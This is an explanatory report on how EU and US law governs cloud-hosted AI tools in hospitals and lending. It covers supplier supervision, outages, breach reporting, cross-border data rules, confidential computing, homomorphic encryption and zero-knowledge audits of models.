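Another approach is for the authorities to supervise the largest suppliers directly. DORA provides for this when a supplier is classified as critical, based on the damage its failure would do, the importance of the firms that depend on it, how far critical functions rely on it, and how hard it is to replace. The EU's financial authorities identified candidates from financial firms' registers of contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*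 (2025). They designated 19 companies in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists large cloud hosts, data centres, network companies and specialists in financial software among them.

Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) explains that the authorities can request information from these companies, inspect them and make recommendations. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Officials said on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable.

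There is a good case for direct supervision. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that third parties caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA, and no single customer can inspect a global cloud company properly. But the supervisor's powers are limited. A designated company may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. The fines, of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day, are for obstructing the supervisor or failing to report back. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a supplier, but this would be hard if many banks depend on it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over cloud companies, even though the list includes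 some EU subsidiaries. A bank also keeps all its duties to its customers when its supplier is designated.

Competition law may give cloud customers more bargaining power. The European Commission has designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). They are the two largest cloud services in the EU, although neither met the law's usual numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Gatekeepers must make it easier for customers to leave and take their data with them. This gives a small hospital's objection slightly more force, but the hospital gains no new right to inspect anything or to be told about a new software library.

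Medical devices have no counterpart to DORA's supervision of critical suppliers. For now, a small hospital's best protection is its contract with the device maker, because the maker is legally required to control its suppliers and wants the hospital's business. The hospital could ask the maker to name every supplier, announce every change that affects the device's output, and share the test results for each new version. A maker that can't do this probably doesn't control its suppliers well enough.

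## What happens when a cloud service fails, is breached or lies abroad?

A hospital can't use a cloud-hosted tool while the cloud service is down, however accurate the tool is. The GDPR and HIPAA therefore treat keeping data available as part of security, along with keeping data confidential and unaltered. For a medical device, availability is also part of safety. Intruders can break into the servers, and a foreign government may be able to demand the data stored on them.

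### Two large outages

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and technicians had to repair each machine in person. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by checking from outside whether hospitals' online services still responded. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% were down for more than two days.

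Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group, cancelled non-urgent operations after the CrowdStrike outage, according to Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Digital Health Insights puts the outage's estimated cost to the health care industry at nearly $2 billion.

The timing leaves little doubt about the cause. Using one of two measures, Tully and colleagues counted 128 outages that day, compared with an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks. But they could not see whether hospital staff had a workaround, and they did not count patients who were harmed. They studied only hospitals that use Epic's health records.

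This was a failure of customers' computers more than of the cloud. The X-ray tool's servers might have kept working while the hospital had no working screen to show the results.

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. Two automated programs had interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database that many other Amazon services rely on. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts.

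### How much does a second host help?

A host that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the lender also kept a copy of its model with a second host that was equally reliable, and the two failed independently, both would be down for only about half a minute a year:

0.001 × 0.001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.009 hours ≈ 32 seconds

In practice, failures often have a shared cause. If a tenth of each host's downtime hit both at once, the lender would lose service for about 53 minutes a year, 100 times as long as if the hosts failed independently. The CrowdStrike update was one such shared cause, since it reached main and backup machines together. A backup therefore protects much better if it runs different software and receives updates at a different time.

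### What fallback does the law expect?

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to restore access to personal data "in a timely manner". HIPAA requires hospitals and their contractors to have backups, a recovery plan and a plan for continuing critical work in an emergency. Neither sets a time limit. The stalled 2025 proposal to revise HIPAA's security rule would require plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours.

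DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, is stricter. It requires a bank to set a recovery time for each function, test its plans at least once a year and prepare for the loss of any supplier that supports a critical function. The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires an American online lender to have only a written plan for responding to security incidents. This difference is reasonable, since a person who can't reach their bank account may be unable to buy food, while a loan applicant can usually wait a day.

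The maker of the X-ray tool must treat a lost connection as a foreseeable fault. The obvious fallback is to send images to the ordinary reading queue. In the English trial, the tool's prioritisation hardly changed the time to diagnosis, so a brief outage should do little harm.

A silent failure is more dangerous. If the radiologist's screen looks the same when the tool has found nothing and when it never received the image, staff may mistake an outage for a normal result. The screen should show "not analysed" when the image was never received. A hospital that has cut its radiology staff because the tool clears normal X-rays may also have too few people to read them all during an outage.

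During an outage, the lender could stop making decisions or switch to a simpler model on another host. The simpler model need not be much less accurate, since logistic regression did almost as well as the best model in Brunholm and colleagues' study. But the lender has to validate the backup too, and base the reasons it gives for any refusal on the model that made the decision.

### Who must hear about a breach?

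Attacks can cause far longer outages than faulty updates. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an average outage of more than 24 days, at a cost of $10 million, when an attack forces a hospital to work without its systems.

In the table's scenario, one intruder copies patients' X-rays from the maker's cloud server and another copies loan applications from the lender's. Few organisations would be subject to the rules in every row.

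| Regime | X-ray tool | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The maker tells the hospital without undue delay. The hospital tells the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely, and tells patients without undue delay if the risk is high. | The same duties for the host and the lender |
| HIPAA | The maker tells the hospital within 60 days, and the hospital tells patients within 60 days. It tells HHS within the same period if at least 500 people are affected, and otherwise once a year. It also tells the media if more than 500 of them live in one state. | Not normally covered |
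| DORA | Not covered | Banks tell their supervisor within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it. Fuller reports follow within 72 hours and a month. The online lender is not covered. |
| Device rules | The maker reports only if the intrusion harmed patients or could do so: within 30 days in the US (5 working days if urgent), and within 15, 10 or 2 days in the EU, depending on severity. | Not covered |
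| FTC Safeguards Rule | Not covered | The lender tells the FTC within 30 days if the intruder took unencrypted data on at least 500 people. |
| California law | The hospital tells patients and the state health department within 15 business days. | The lender tells the people affected within 30 days. If they number more than 500, it tells the attorney general within 15 days after that. |

A long chain of suppliers can delay telling patients about a breach. Under HIPAA, the hospital's 60 days to notify them normally start when the hospital itself learns of the breach, even if an independent contractor was slow to report it. If the cloud host, the maker and the hospital each took the full 60 days, patients would wait 180 days, although all three must also avoid unreasonable delay. The GDPR sets no fixed limit for the maker. A hospital should therefore set a deadline in the contract, such as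 24 hours.

A breach at 700Credit, an American company that supplies credit reports to car dealers, shows the harm that can follow when a business partner does not report an intrusion. According to the company, intruders broke into one of its partners in July 2025 and found a way to request consumers' records through the connection between the two firms. The partner did not tell 700Credit, which noticed suspicious activity only in late October. By then the intruders had copied data on more than 5.6 million people, including Social Security numbers. 700Credit's own system was also at fault, because it did not check that whoever requested a record was the customer who had ordered it.

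Most of these rules are about stolen data, so they may not cover an attack that only makes a system less accurate. An intruder might lower the lender's cut-off from a 6% risk of default to 3% without copying any data. The lender would then refuse hundreds of good applicants, but neither California's breach law nor the Safeguards Rule would require it to tell anyone. The GDPR counts unauthorised changes to personal data as a breach, but a cut-off is not personal data. A bank might have to report the change under DORA, and the maker of an X-ray tool would have to report similar tampering if it could harm patients.

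### Would fewer reports be better?

The Council of the EU wants to relax the GDPR's breach-reporting rules. Under the position it agreed in October 2026, companies would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Council must still negotiate with Parliament, so these changes are not law.

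According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, the Commission had proposed the same threshold and deadline, but with one reporting portal for the whole EU. The Council prefers a portal in each country. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that there would be an information point at EU level.

In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked for a "genuinely single entry point" that also covered DORA and the AI Act. The request makes sense for a lender with customers in ten countries, but a hospital would gain little because it deals mostly with its own country's authorities.

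Europe's data-protection authorities supported a higher threshold for reporting breaches to them and a longer deadline, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Fewer trivial reports would leave them more time for serious ones. But companies already have to tell the people affected when the risk is high. If the same threshold applied to both duties, a company that wrongly judged the risk to be lower would tell nobody, and the authority could not correct the mistake. Stolen X-rays would usually count as high-risk, so their theft would still have to be reported.

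### When do data leave the EU?

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Letting someone abroad see the data counts as a transfer, so an engineer in Texas who logs in to a server in Frankfurt can cause one. An organisation has three main options:

- The Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately.
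- The parties use approved safeguards, most often the Commission's standard contract clauses.
- A narrow exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

The Commission's decision on the United States covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and promise to follow its principles. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The framework dates from 2023. The EU's Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data and Europeans had no proper way to complain.

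Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new framework as well. He argued that the American court that hears Europeans' complaints is not independent and that the agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court rejected the case in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed, and Duball wrote on 19 November 2026 that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled.

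A newer threat to the framework is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the FTC without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the European Commission's decision refers to the FTC's independence. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that this independence may now be gone. Max Schrems, whose cases ended both earlier frameworks, announced another lawsuit in July, according to *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026), but had not filed it by mid-November. Duball reports that at a privacy conference in November, the American official in charge of the framework said the FTC can still enforce the rules, and a European Commission official was also confident that the ruling would not affect the framework. The FTC does keep its powers, but that doesn't answer the objection that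 a president could now dismiss commissioners for using them.

A hospital that relies on the framework should have standard clauses ready in case the judges strike it down. The clauses would help if the judges objected only to the FTC's position, but much less if they objected to American surveillance, because an organisation using the clauses must itself check whether the other country's law undermines them.

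### Can American law reach a server in Europe?

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. An order can therefore cover data held in Paris if the company that runs the data centre is subject to American law. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not sufficient reason for a transfer unless an international agreement supports it, so the provider could face conflicting duties.

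ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that a Microsoft France representative admitted to a French inquiry that the company would have to comply with a legitimate American order for data. He said that no such order had yet led it to hand over the data of a European company or public body. This is Microsoft's own account, but it suggests that such orders are rare. How much their rarity matters depends on the data, because a single order for a national health database could affect more people than thousands of orders for individual mailboxes.

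### Where may health data be stored?

HIPAA does not require American hospitals to keep patient data in the United States. But since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give China, Russia and a few other countries access to bulk health or financial data on Americans.

In France, a company that hosts patient data for a hospital needs a special certificate, and hosting without one can bring a €45,000 fine and three years in prison, according to the Agence du Numérique en Santé (2026). A decree of March 2026 requires hosts to store the data in the EEA, though AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* notes that it still allows transfers outside it, including remote access, under the GDPR's conditions. An American company's French data centre can meet these rules. According to Mondaq, only a stricter certificate, SecNumCloud, requires protection from foreign law,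 partly by limiting who may own and run the host.

The most disputed case is the Health Data Hub, a national platform that gives researchers access to health data and has used Microsoft's cloud since 2019. In 2020 a French court acknowledged that American authorities might gain access to the data, according to InterHop (2020), a group that campaigned against the arrangement, but the court let the platform continue. The government promised that year to move the platform off Microsoft's cloud. Guardans (2026) notes in *Are We Ready?* that it had not done so by early 2026, although a law of May 2024 required sovereign hosting.

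Because of American law, the data-protection authority also refused to let the platform hold the full national dataset permanently, PYMNTS reports. But it approved a narrower project for the European Medicines Agency. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld that approval in March 2026, according to *The Council of State validates Microsofts hosting of health data for research*. So hosting by an American company can comply with the GDPR even where national law is stricter.

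In April 2026 the platform, officially the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), chose the French company Scaleway. The platform expects to host a copy of the main national database between late 2026 and early 2027. Scaleway did not yet have the SecNumCloud certificate when it won, but it cites the credibility of its plan to obtain one.

The platform's director, Hela Ghariani, described the move under oath in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026). Eight providers made offers, but none met all of the more than 350 technical requirements, so the platform will have to work around some missing features. Ghariani expected no substantial difference in price in the long run. The main extra cost will come from running both systems for 12 to 18 months, because more than 250 projects still depend on Microsoft's system.

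France has spent €75 million on hospitals' own research databases, but its national audit office found in November 2026 that they were not fully protected from foreign control, according to Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*.

The EU's rule is looser than France's. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation that will give researchers access to health data across the EU, requires national access bodies to store the data in the EU. Ghariani explained that they may also use a host subject to the law of a country that the Commission considers adequate. If the Court of Justice struck down the Data Privacy Framework, American hosts would no longer qualify under that option.

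### Does keeping data at home protect people?

Storing data locally helps most in protecting it from foreign governments, but only if a local company also controls the servers. Local storage also makes the host easier for a national regulator to inspect. It does not protect against ordinary intruders. The 700Credit breach involved American data at an American company, and a rule requiring the company to keep the data in the United States would not have prevented it.

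Local storage could weaken security if the local hosts are worse. Ghariani told the inquiry that French cloud services had improved since 2023 in areas such as access control and encryption keys. This supports the platform's claim that it could not easily have moved much earlier, but it doesn't excuse choosing Microsoft without a competitive tender in the first place.

When a rule restricts where data can be stored, resilience depends on how large an area it allows. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took hundreds of public services offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no backup elsewhere. A second site in another Korean city would have saved the files. But a whole country can also be in danger. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine relaxed its rules on keeping state data at home so that it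 could move records abroad. Its largest bank later moved its systems to foreign cloud servers as well. A rule that keeps data within a small country may prevent the distant backups that an EEA-wide rule would allow.

The last drawback is less varied test data. If one X-ray in 1,000 shows a rare condition, 20,000 images from one country contain about 20 cases. If a tool finds 18 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 70% to 97%. Testing on 20,000 images from each of five countries would provide about 100 cases, and if the tool found 90 of them, the interval would narrow to about 83% to 94%. The maker would also learn whether the tool works on different scanners and patients.

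National rules may hinder such tests. Ghariani expects France to refuse to share data with countries that have weaker storage rules, and the courts to settle the resulting disputes. The Commission plans to finish adopting the detailed security requirements by mid-2027.

Makers can avoid much of the problem by sending the model to the data. Each country would run the same version on its own X-rays and return only counts of correct and incorrect results. These counts are enough to measure sensitivity, but the maker could not look at the images its tool got wrong, so finding the cause of the errors would take longer.

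## Can encryption and cryptographic proofs satisfy several duties at once?

A hospital can encrypt an X-ray both in transit to the cloud and in storage there. But the server normally has to decrypt the image before a model can analyse it, and the host or an intruder could then read it. Protected hardware and homomorphic encryption are meant to prevent this. Zero-knowledge proofs instead let a company show that a model has a certain property, such as robustness, without revealing the model.

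### How does protected hardware work?

Some processors can seal off part of a machine, called an enclave, so that the machine's other software and its administrators can't read what is inside. Cloud companies sell this as "confidential computing". The hospital's X-ray tool could use it as follows:

1. The maker loads its software into the enclave.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it, which is called attestation.
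3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved.
4. If they match, the hospital sends the encrypted X-ray and gives the enclave the key.
5. The enclave decrypts the image, runs the model and encrypts the result for the hospital.

The model does the same calculations as before, so its accuracy should not change. Uddin and colleagues describe the speed as close to normal. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries, though the slowdown might be different for an imaging model.

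Attestation can also reveal unannounced updates. If the cloud host replaces an image-processing library inside the enclave, the fingerprint changes, and the hospital's system can stop sending X-rays until the maker has tested the new version.

The hospital still has to trust the maker's software, because a fingerprint shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. It must also trust the hardware manufacturer. The attacks Foreshadow (2018) and Plundervolt (2019) broke the protection of Intel's enclaves. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use another attack, TEE.fail, to extract secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. A cloud host has physical access to its servers, so protected hardware makes spying by the host harder but does not rule it out.

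### How can a server use data it can't read?

With homomorphic encryption, the server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer. It never has the key, so the customer does not have to trust the chip.

Take the earlier credit model, which approves an applicant if 3*i* − 4*d* + 1 is above zero. If income *i* is 2 and debt *d* is 1, the score is 3. In a toy version of a common scheme, the lender's secret key is 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, as a clock does at 12. To encrypt a number *m*, the lender picks a random number *a* and a small error *e*, and calculates:

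b = 7a + 100m + e

It then sends the server only *a* and *b*.

| | m (secret) | e (secret) | a (sent) | b (sent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 3 | 1,234 | 8,841 |
| Debt | 1 | −2 | 2,051 | 4,455 |

The server multiplies the income pair by 3, subtracts 4 times the debt pair and adds 100 to *b* for the constant. It gets *a* = 5,498 and *b* = 8,803, from which it learns nothing about the applicant. The lender subtracts 7 × 5,498 from 8,803, wraps around to get 317, divides by 100 and rounds to 3, the correct score.

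The errors make the scheme secure. Without them, anyone who knew a few of the original numbers could find the key by simple algebra. A real key contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Finding it from many of these slightly wrong equations is called the learning with errors (LWE) problem, which cryptographers believe is very hard.

But the errors grow as the server calculates. Here they have reached 17, and if they passed 50, the score would round to the wrong number. Multiplying two encrypted numbers makes the errors grow much faster. A procedure called bootstrapping can shrink them, but it is so slow that many systems avoid it and limit the number of multiplications instead.

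A simple credit model therefore suits homomorphic encryption much better than a large neural network does. Neural networks also use functions that are not sums or products, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Developers often replace these with approximations, which can reduce accuracy. In 2016, Microsoft researchers' CryptoNets recognised encrypted handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, but a batch took about four minutes even if it contained just one digit. Methods have improved since then, but each digit image had only 784 pixels, far fewer than a chest X-ray.

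Hiding the data also makes it harder to keep the tool accurate. The maker can't look at the X-rays its tool gets wrong, or see when a new machine has changed how the X-rays look. The encryption also doesn't show that the server ran the right model.

### Are encrypted data still personal data?

Encrypted patient records are still personal data for the hospital, which has the key. The GDPR treats encryption as a security measure, and using it doesn't exempt the hospital from the regulation. After a breach, however, the hospital need not tell patients about stolen data that the thief can't read.

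It is less clear whether the host handles personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of names might not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. A host that computes on homomorphically encrypted X-rays could argue that this applies to it, but the argument is weaker for protected hardware, because the host's own machine decrypts the data. The court also held that the duty to tell people who receives their data depends on whether the sender can identify them, so the hospital should still name the host, and would be wise to sign the usual contract with it. HIPAA is clearer, because the American health department treats a host as a business associate even if it doesn't have the key.

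Homomorphic encryption could help most with transfers abroad. In 2021 Europe's data-protection authorities said they knew of no effective technical protection when a foreign cloud company needs readable data and its government has excessive powers to demand it. Homomorphic encryption lets the company process data while it stays encrypted, so the company could hand over only encrypted files in response to an order under the American CLOUD Act.

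### Do the new lattice attacks break homomorphic encryption?

LWE is one of a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The most efficient homomorphic systems use a variant called Ring-LWE, which replaces lists of numbers with polynomials. The extra structure makes calculations faster, but it might also help an attacker.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that it had found using AI. They include a quantum attack on some versions of Ring-LWE and a related problem, Module-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream systems with ordinary computers. It also reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE,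 and that some of its results strengthen the case for these unstructured lattices.

If *n* is the degree of the polynomials and their number stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly like this:

n^(c × log n), for some constant c

This growth is much slower than cryptographers expected, but the formula doesn't give the actual number of steps. With *n* = 256, as in two current American encryption and signature standards, and *c* = 1, it would give only 2^64 steps. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of those standards would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, which is far out of reach. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) therefore advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now.

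CIRG's assessment does not mention homomorphic encryption, which may need its own check because the attack's advantage grows with the degree of the polynomials. The American standards keep the degree at 256 and add more polynomials to increase security. Stehling (2024), in *Homomorphic Post-Quantum Cryptography*, studied moving homomorphic schemes to that approach, because those based on Ring-LWE normally raise the degree instead, commonly to 8,192 or more. The attack might therefore have a greater advantage against these schemes, but that doesn't make it practical.

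*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) states that threatening today's deployed systems would take "computational resources of astronomical proportions". Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer but also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. CIRG reached a similar conclusion about the standards, though it expects the attack to improve.

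CIRG recommends building systems whose owners can quickly switch encryption schemes. A hospital should ask for this, but switching would protect only future data. An intruder who copied encrypted X-rays today could keep them until someone found a way to decrypt them, and health data can stay sensitive for decades.

### How can a company prove something about a secret model?

A hospital may want evidence that the X-ray tool is robust, while the maker wants to keep its model secret. A zero-knowledge proof can satisfy both in three steps:

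1. **Commit.** The maker publishes a code computed from the model. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the maker can't later substitute a different model that matches it.
2. **Prove.** The maker computes a proof that the committed model has the stated property.
3. **Verify.** The hospital checks the proof against the code without seeing the model. A false claim has almost no chance of passing.

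*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduces PANDA, a system that does this for local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given input alters the result.

Because it is impossible to test every possible small change one by one, PANDA uses an existing method, CROWN, which follows the whole range of changed inputs through the network at once. Wherever the network applies a function that isn't a straight line, CROWN bounds it between two straight lines. For example, if the input *z* to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output is never below the line *z* and never above the line 0.75*z* + 0.75. These lines make it easy to calculate the worst case for the network's final scores. If the original answer still has the highest score in the worst case, the result is robust.

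Finding good lines can take a long time, so PANDA searches for them outside the proof and proves only that the chosen lines fit. For a ReLU, it checks the upper line at the two ends of the range. For smoother functions, it checks at most four points for each line.

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2.9 million parameters, ReLU | 226 seconds | 10 seconds | 17 MB |
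| Handwritten digits, same layout, a smoother function (tanh) | 334 seconds | 14 seconds | 32 MB |
| Medical questions sorted into high and low risk, small network | 23 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 3 MB |

This is a large advance, since an earlier system could handle only about 100 parameters. But each proof covers a single input. Proving robustness for 1,000 digits on the first network would take one processor core about 63 hours. The work also grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling the width of every layer would make a proof take about eight times as long. The main X-ray model in the differential privacy study was about 17 times as large as the biggest network here.

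Zhong and colleagues measured these times without the feature that keeps the model secret, which they expect to add only a small constant factor. Their proofs apply to a version of the calculation that uses rounded numbers. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every result that CROWN had confirmed, but there is no mathematical guarantee that proofs for the rounded version always hold for the original model. A failed proof doesn't show that a result is fragile, because CROWN's lines may be too far apart. Proving that a tool's reading of an X-ray is robust also doesn't prove that the reading is correct.

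### Could a bank prove its credit model to a supervisor?

Banks now give supervisors and outside validators reports, customer data and sometimes the model itself. Uddin and colleagues propose ZK-SR117, which would replace part of this exchange with cryptographic proofs. They list nine checks based on the older American guidance on model risk and have built two.

The system was tested on 32,768 American mortgage applications from 2022. A single proof for all of them was not feasible, so the applications were divided into 32 batches and each batch's results were proved separately. One check measures the gap in the model's approval rates between groups of applicants. It took under 4 seconds per proof, and the combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. The other check measures calibration and took about 15 seconds per proof, or eight minutes in total.

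To prevent the bank from choosing favorable records, the full design requires it to commit to its data first. A random number it can't control then determines which records to test. The experiments used a fixed, published number, so this protection is still mostly unimplemented.

Some of the project's records also contained a placeholder code that the software read as a real, extreme value, which distorted both the proofs and the approval gap. Uddin and colleagues noticed this and published a rule for cleaning the data. A valid proof could have certified a meaningless number if they had missed the problem.

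Protected hardware could run the same checks faster and with less engineering, but the supervisor would have to trust the hardware manufacturer, whereas a proof relies on mathematics. Uddin and colleagues leave the choice between hardware and proofs to supervisors.

### How can a certified model fail?

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, produced a model that passed an accuracy audit with a score of over 99% but was right less than 30% of the time on new cases from the same population. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

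The cryptography worked as intended, and the proof correctly showed that the committed model gave the right answers for the audit cases. But the company knew those cases before it committed to a model, so it could train the model to get them right and follow a completely different rule everywhere else.

The same trick works on fairness audits. In one set of tests, a model appeared to treat men and women equally during the audit but afterwards based its decisions almost entirely on sex. A proof that the company had trained the model correctly did not help, because the problem lay in the training data. Common statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the problem either.

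Proofs of differential privacy have a related gap. A company can follow the training procedure but enter one borrower's record ten times. The proof would still be valid, but an ε of 1 would become roughly 10 for that borrower.

These results show what a dishonest company could do, not how certified models usually perform. Most of the experiments used decision trees, though early tests suggest the attacks also work on other models. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine earlier certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because their designers had not specified when the company would see the audit data.

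The remedy is for the company to commit to its model first. The auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, independently of the model and its training data, and the company proves its results on those. Drawing random records from a bank's own files would not be enough if the bank had already trained its model on them.

The auditor also needs enough cases. Suppose it wants an error rate of at most *t*, draws *n* cases and passes any model with a measured error rate of up to *t* + δ. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ is at most:

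2 × e^(−2nδ²)

For a target of 5%, this gives:

| Fresh cases | Highest measured error rate that passes | Highest likely true error rate | Chance of passing a worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 40,000 | 6% | 7% | Under 0.1% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Overall error is the wrong target for a rare disease, because a tool that declared everybody healthy would very probably pass. To certify sensitivity with the margin in the first row, the auditor would need 10,000 X-rays that show cancer, found among about 500,000 unselected X-rays if 2% of patients have it. A lender has to wait a year for new outcomes and gets them only for people who received a loan.

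The company has now seen the test cases, so the auditor can't keep reusing them. Showing them to the company also creates a new privacy problem, since they may be real patients' X-rays. An enclave could hold both the model and the X-rays, so that neither side would see the other's secrets. This would be faster than a proof, but both sides would again have to trust the hardware.

### Would a proof satisfy a regulator?

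The AI Act's article on accuracy and robustness does not mention cryptographic proofs. A developer could include one in its documentation, but an authority would not have to accept it as sufficient. Britain's ICO published guidance in 2023 that covers using enclaves, homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs to protect personal data, but this does not mean the ICO would accept a proof as evidence that a model is accurate.

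Regulators also have less need for these proofs than customers do. The AI Act lets authorities demand a high-risk system's documentation, training data and, if necessary, source code, all of which they must keep confidential. A small hospital has no such power over a device maker, so it has more to gain from a proof it can check in seconds.

A proof about a model cannot satisfy some duties. Only a study of real patients, like the English trial, can show whether faster X-ray reports lead to earlier diagnosis. A proof also does not show that the input data is accurate, so a lender could prove that it correctly calculated a score from a credit file full of mistakes.

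A proof also can't replace an explanation, but it could make a plain one more trustworthy. Attaching a 17-megabyte proof would not clarify the kind of complex formula that the judges in CK's case considered insufficient. But a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved the application if they had €2,000 less debt, and attach a proof that its committed model gives that result. The applicant would only need to read the explanation, since a consumer group could check the proof.
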